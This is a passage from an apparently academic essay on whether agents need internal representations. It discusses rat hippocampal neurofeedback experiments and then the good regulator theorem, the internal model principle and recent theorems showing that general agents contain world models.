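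Three rats succeeded at both tasks and a fourth failed at both. The three averaged 15.1 seconds per trial when they moved themselves by brain activity, compared with 6.9 seconds when they ran. To check that the rats were aiming at the marker, the researchers kept their paths but shuffled the marker's positions, and the paths then took much longer to reach it. In the second task, the rats kept the ball almost still for at least eight seconds on 38 occasions, and on 34 of these they guided the object to the marker or held it there.

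The rat could, however, see the marked place from where it was, and could see whether the object was getting closer to it. Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) removed both kinds of help in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*. Six rats explored a maze with two arms, then stayed near a reward port in the middle, where opaque walls hid the ends of the arms. A tone announced a reward whenever a rat's hippocampus produced the pattern for the end of one arm. Every three days the researchers switched the target to the other arm, with no cue to show which arm was the target.

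All six rats earned the maximum of 75 rewards in at least some sessions. The pattern for the target occurred about twice as often as in earlier sessions in which the rats had earned rewards by turning their heads. The pattern for the near end of the same arm, which they could partly see, did not become more common. In 65 to 75 per cent of the rewarded events, the activity indicated only the target or moved to it without indicating the places in between.

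An observer can decode these patterns, and they occur when the place is out of sight, so they pass two of the three tests applied to Fitzpatrick's agent. It is less clear whether they pass the third, the test of use, because the experimenters' computer turned the patterns into movements or tones. Coulter and colleagues cite earlier work in which artificially activating the pattern for a distant place was enough to produce behaviour associated with that place, which suggests that a rat's own brain can use such patterns too.

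Coulter's experiment had only two targets and many days of training, so its rats may merely have learned to produce whatever brain activity brought a reward, as they might learn to press a lever. That explanation is less plausible for Lai's experiment, where the marker kept moving to arbitrary places and the rats did well within their first nine sessions. They couldn't have learned a separate response for each place, so they must have drawn on the scheme of patterns that their brains already used when they ran around the arena. A scheme that covers a whole arena comes close to what Haugeland's third condition requires. It also doesn't depend on language, whereas Salay holds that representation does.

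Kiverstein and Rietveld could call this re-enactment, since the rat's hippocampus does again what it did when the rat was there. But the rats also control which place they re-enact. In Lai's second task, the rat selected a pattern to suit its goal, held it for seconds at a time and then changed it for the next goal. Degenaar and Myin mention such control as a possible reason to think that imagery involves representations, but set it aside because it is separate from absence. Anyone who calls this re-enactment would have to explain how the rat controls the pattern without using it as a stand-in for the place.

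Neither experiment shows that rats ordinarily plan or remember in this way. Researchers could test this by letting a rat choose its own route to a hidden reward, replacing the pattern for the reward's location with the pattern for another place just before the rat sets off, and seeing whether it goes to that other place.

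## Theorems on whether a successful agent must contain a model

Experiments on rats, ants and evolved robots show how particular agents succeed at a task. They can't show that every successful agent needs an internal representation, because someone might always build another that succeeds without one. A few theorems do make a claim this general, that any agent good enough at a certain kind of task must contain, or be, a model of its surroundings.

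"Model" means something different in each theorem, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous. So we have to ask whether each theorem covers agents with a single narrow task, whether the model is in the agent or in an observer's description, and whether the model stands in for anything.

### Every good regulator

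The oldest of these theorems is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby (1970) proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator responds to disturbances so as to keep some outcome steady. Suppose a building's heating and cooling system can sense the weather, and its three possible responses produce these room temperatures:

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
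|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 15° | 10° |
| Mild | 25° | 20° | 15° |
| Hot | 30° | 25° | 20° |

A heating and cooling system can keep a room at the same temperature every day only by heating in cold weather, doing nothing in mild weather and cooling in hot weather. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero if the room is always at 20 degrees. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy always gives the same response to the same disturbance. Each disturbance therefore maps to one response, and they call this mapping a model.

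For the proof, suppose the best regulator sometimes responded to mild days in one way and sometimes in another, and the two responses produced different temperatures. It could then lower the entropy by choosing more often the response that gives the more common temperature, so it wasn't the best regulator. Any responses it mixes must therefore have the same result, and it can drop all but one of them.

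The title claims more than this. A regulator that chooses between two equally good responses by tossing a coin is just as successful but has no such mapping. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such cases but call them "unnecessarily complex".

A mapping is also a very weak kind of model. If the building were so well insulated that it stayed at 20 degrees in any weather, a regulator that never did anything would count as having one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object to the theorem for this reason. Even the regulator in the table needs no information about what would happen if it heated the building on a hot day. It also senses the weather directly, so its mapping doesn't stand in for anything absent. The theorem covers narrow tasks, and the mapping is a real feature of the regulator, but Conant and Ashby go much too far in concluding that a successful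 and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes the writer John Wentworth, who thought the theorem's original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" of any in mathematics. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth argues that an information bottleneck can force a regulator to build a model in a stronger sense. For example, an agent that has to store a short summary of its observations before it learns its task can't simply store the right response.

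### Regulation with no error left

Control engineers have a stronger result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states informally that a good controller has, built into it, a model of the process that produces the signals it must track.

A car's cruise control shows why. Suppose a long hill calls for 10 extra units of throttle. A controller that adds 2 units for every kilometre per hour of lost speed can supply them only while the car is 5 kilometres per hour too slow. To remove the error completely, the controller can add up the error over time and set the throttle from the total. The total grows until the car is back at the right speed, then stays constant and keeps supplying the 10 units. The component that keeps this total, called an integrator, is a model of a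 constant disturbance in that it holds a constant value when there is no error to add. If the hills rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need a component that oscillated at the same rate.

Wonham's proof relies on four conditions:

- Stability: wherever the system starts, it ends up following a pattern that the outside signal determines.
- Perfect regulation: the error falls to exactly zero and stays there.
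- Error feedback: once the error is zero, nothing outside drives the controller.
- Detectability: different states of the outside signal leave the controller in different states.

When the error is zero, the controller receives no news, yet it has to keep matching a signal that may be changing. Its own states must therefore change in step with the signal. In symbols,

α_C(γ(e)) = γ(α_E(e))

where e is a state of the outside signal, γ(e) is the controller state that goes with it, and α_E and α_C move the signal and the controller forward by one step. Wonham also argues that if regulation stays perfect when the system's parameters change slightly, error feedback is unavoidable, so that condition need not be assumed separately.

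The principle covers an agent with one narrow task, and it puts the model inside the controller. The model also plausibly counts as a stand-in. If the hill suddenly ends, the integrator keeps supplying 10 units for a moment and the car speeds up, much as the electric fish's negative image persists after the stimulus stops. However, an integrator can represent only the size of a constant disturbance.

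Perfect regulation is a demanding condition. Watt's governor doesn't meet it, because each valve opening requires a different arm angle and therefore a different speed. As a result, the engine settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load. A robot that hovers near a lamp doesn't meet the condition either.

### Beliefs that an observer assigns

In their 2025 theorem for embodied agents, Virgo and colleagues drop almost all these conditions. They describe the agent and its surroundings as two coupled deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. The goal is a set of acceptable combined states. An agent counts as a good regulator if there is a *regulating set*, a non-empty collection of acceptable combined states that the two systems never leave once in it.

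Suppose a room warms by 1 degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by 1 degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The goal is to keep the room between 18 and 22 degrees. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater on, it warms to 21, cools to 19, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. The states in the cycle form a regulating set.

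An observer can now assign beliefs to the thermostat using the rule

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in the regulating set}

where x is the thermostat's state and y is the temperature. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a sensible person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20 degrees would expect 20 or 21 after a minute of heating. A reading of 21 would settle it. At that reading the thermostat switches off and its assigned belief becomes "20 or 21", which is vaguer than it could be but still includes the truth.

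Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that update consistently in this way and always imply that the goal is met. The proof is short because a set of states that the system never leaves is the same mathematical object as a set of beliefs that never exclude the truth.

The observer has a choice of beliefs, though. A larger regulating set also works for this thermostat:

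| Heater | Belief from the smaller set | Belief from the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 degrees | 18 to 21 degrees |
| Off | 20 or 21 degrees | 19 to 22 degrees |

Nothing in the thermostat makes one column more correct than the other. The observer also decides where the agent ends and what its goal is. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, but they think the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

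The theorem covers every narrow task, including a doorstop's task of holding a door open. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief assigned to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which changes as clues come in. They place many simulated agents, including Beer's, somewhere between the two.

The reactive robots in the T-maze show that an observer can assign a belief to an agent that has no internal stand-in for what the belief is about. Such a robot's only state is its latest sensor reading, but because it stays near the wall on the cue's side, an observer can interpret the reading "left wall close by" as the belief that the cue was on the left. The cue is now absent, and the robot's position, not its controller, preserved the information about it.

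*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes systems that are models from systems that have them, and puts the governor in the first group. It suggests that saying a system *has* a model is justified if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. By that standard, attributing beliefs to the thermostat adds nothing, because its switching rule already predicts what it will do. Attributing a home vector to an ant does better, since it lets researchers predict where the ant will search after someone has moved it.

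### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals, and present it as an answer to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of each transition never changes. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two possible actions and doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, or choices between such sequences, and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. They also assume that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

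Given this, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An experimenter offers a robot two ways to succeed in 10 pushes. It can press a green button first and then have the door open more than r times, or press a red button first and then have it open at most r times. Green is the better choice for every r up to 6, because the door will probably open more than 6 times, and red is better from 7 upwards. If an ideal robot switches to red at 7, the door's probability of opening must be between about 65 and 74 per cent. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

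For a less than ideal agent, the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Even an agent with δ at 0.9 would reveal the probability to within about 0.06 at a depth of 1,001.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumption did not hold. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

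The theorem doesn't extend to agents with narrow tasks. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in its next step needn't reveal anything definite about any transition probability, because the agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work.

An agent with one long-term goal falls in between. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) assumes that an observer initially knows nothing about the environment and then learns which policy is optimal for a single reward. The observer gains n log m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model has 1,900 independent probabilities. An informal companion piece, *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, warns that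 this does not come close to showing that the agent contains anything worth calling a world model.

### Is the recovered model a stand-in?

The model that Richens and colleagues recover has to match the real transition probabilities, so it is more than an observer's choice. But they recover it from the agent's *policy*, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation for every goal. They say explicitly that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

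The robot at the sticky door could store a list of answers, green up to 6 and red from 7. The point where the answers change encodes the door's probability, but that may not make the list a representation of the door. The cuts in a key encode the heights of the pins in a lock, and a locksmith can work out the lock from them, but we wouldn't normally say that the key represents the lock.

But the key comparison understates what the robot does. The robot has to choose a button before pushing the door, so its choice depends on events that haven't happened yet, and something in the robot guides the choice in their place. If it had to cope with thousands of doors and any combination of goals, storing a separate list for each would soon take an enormous amount of memory. Storing each door's probability once and calculating the answers would take far less, and would come close to Haugeland's general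 scheme. This efficiency is a good reason to expect internal representations in a very versatile agent, but it is not part of the proof.

Work from 2026 extends the theorem and exposes its limits. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose at random and agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because with no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts. Only its first choice, between the two options, requires knowledge of the probability. Cifuentes adds that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world at all. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs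 with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) instead recovers a model of the agent's observations, assuming the agent can repeatedly start again.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that any suboptimal agent that responds only to the current state and its goal will do arbitrarily badly, compared with an optimal agent, at some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test one transition at a time and conclude only that the agent's model is accurate for the transitions that pass, since it may be wrong about the others.

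### When memory has to differ

None of these results identifies a particular inner state that an agent must have to deal with something absent. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) come closest in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* They consider an agent that may be in either of two environments and isn't told which. Every near-optimal policy sometimes leads to the same observed state in both, but the right action there depends on the environment. They prove that if an agent does well in both environments, its memory on reaching that state must differ between them.

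The agent acts only on its goal and its memory, which may include what it observes now. If its memory were the same in both environments, it would act the same way in both, and so would often be wrong in at least one.

Yamin and colleagues also calculate how different the memories must be. Suppose there is no discount for delay, the agent always reaches the shared state, a wrong action there reduces value by 1 unit, and the agent falls at most 0.1 units short of the best possible result. Someone who saw only the agent's memory at that point could then tell the two environments apart at least 90 per cent of the time.

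This theorem applies even to narrow tasks, since it requires only one goal and two environments. Memory here is an inner state that guides the agent in place of something it can't observe, so it meets the first two of Haugeland's conditions. It needn't meet the third, because a single latch that is on in one environment and off in the other would be enough memory. Yamin and colleagues also prove that a model of the local dynamics can be recovered from memory, but they assume that the memory already contains enough to predict the results of a suitable range of one-step tests.

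The first theorem applies only when the agent reaches the same observed state whichever action is right. It doesn't apply to the reactive T-maze robots, because they arrive at the junction with different readings after different cues. A desert ant on a bare salt pan has no such differences to guide it.

### Why simple robots are not counterexamples

Theorems that successful agents must contain models are consistent with robots that do their jobs without internal representations. Each theorem either doesn't apply to such a robot or defines "model" loosely enough that the robot has one.

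| Theorem | Why a simple robot doesn't refute it |
|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | A fixed response to each disturbance counts as a model |
| Internal model principle | The robot never reduces its error to exactly zero |
| Virgo and colleagues | An observer can assign the robot beliefs, however trivial |
| Richens and colleagues | The robot has only one goal, or very few |
| Yamin and colleagues | The robot's movements give it different readings where it needs different actions |

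For the same reasons, the theorems can't show that these robots represent anything. Applied to Garner and Egbert's light-seeking robot, the good regulator theorem shows at most that a mapping describes the robot's responses, which Garner and Egbert never denied. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues also lets us attribute a consistent set of beliefs to the robot, but it would let us do the same for a doorstop. The other three theorems would apply only if the robot had abilities that nobody has claimed it has.

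People are much closer to the versatile agents that Richens and colleagues describe, since they can take on new goals and pursue them through many steps. But the theorem requires a minimum level of success across a specified set of goals, which people might not reach because they are often poor at judging probabilities. A researcher applying the theorem to a person would have to offer them choices like the one at the sticky door and check whether the points at which they switched matched the real probabilities. A good match would show that the person had information about the door, but the researcher would still have to examine their brain to find out what form it took.
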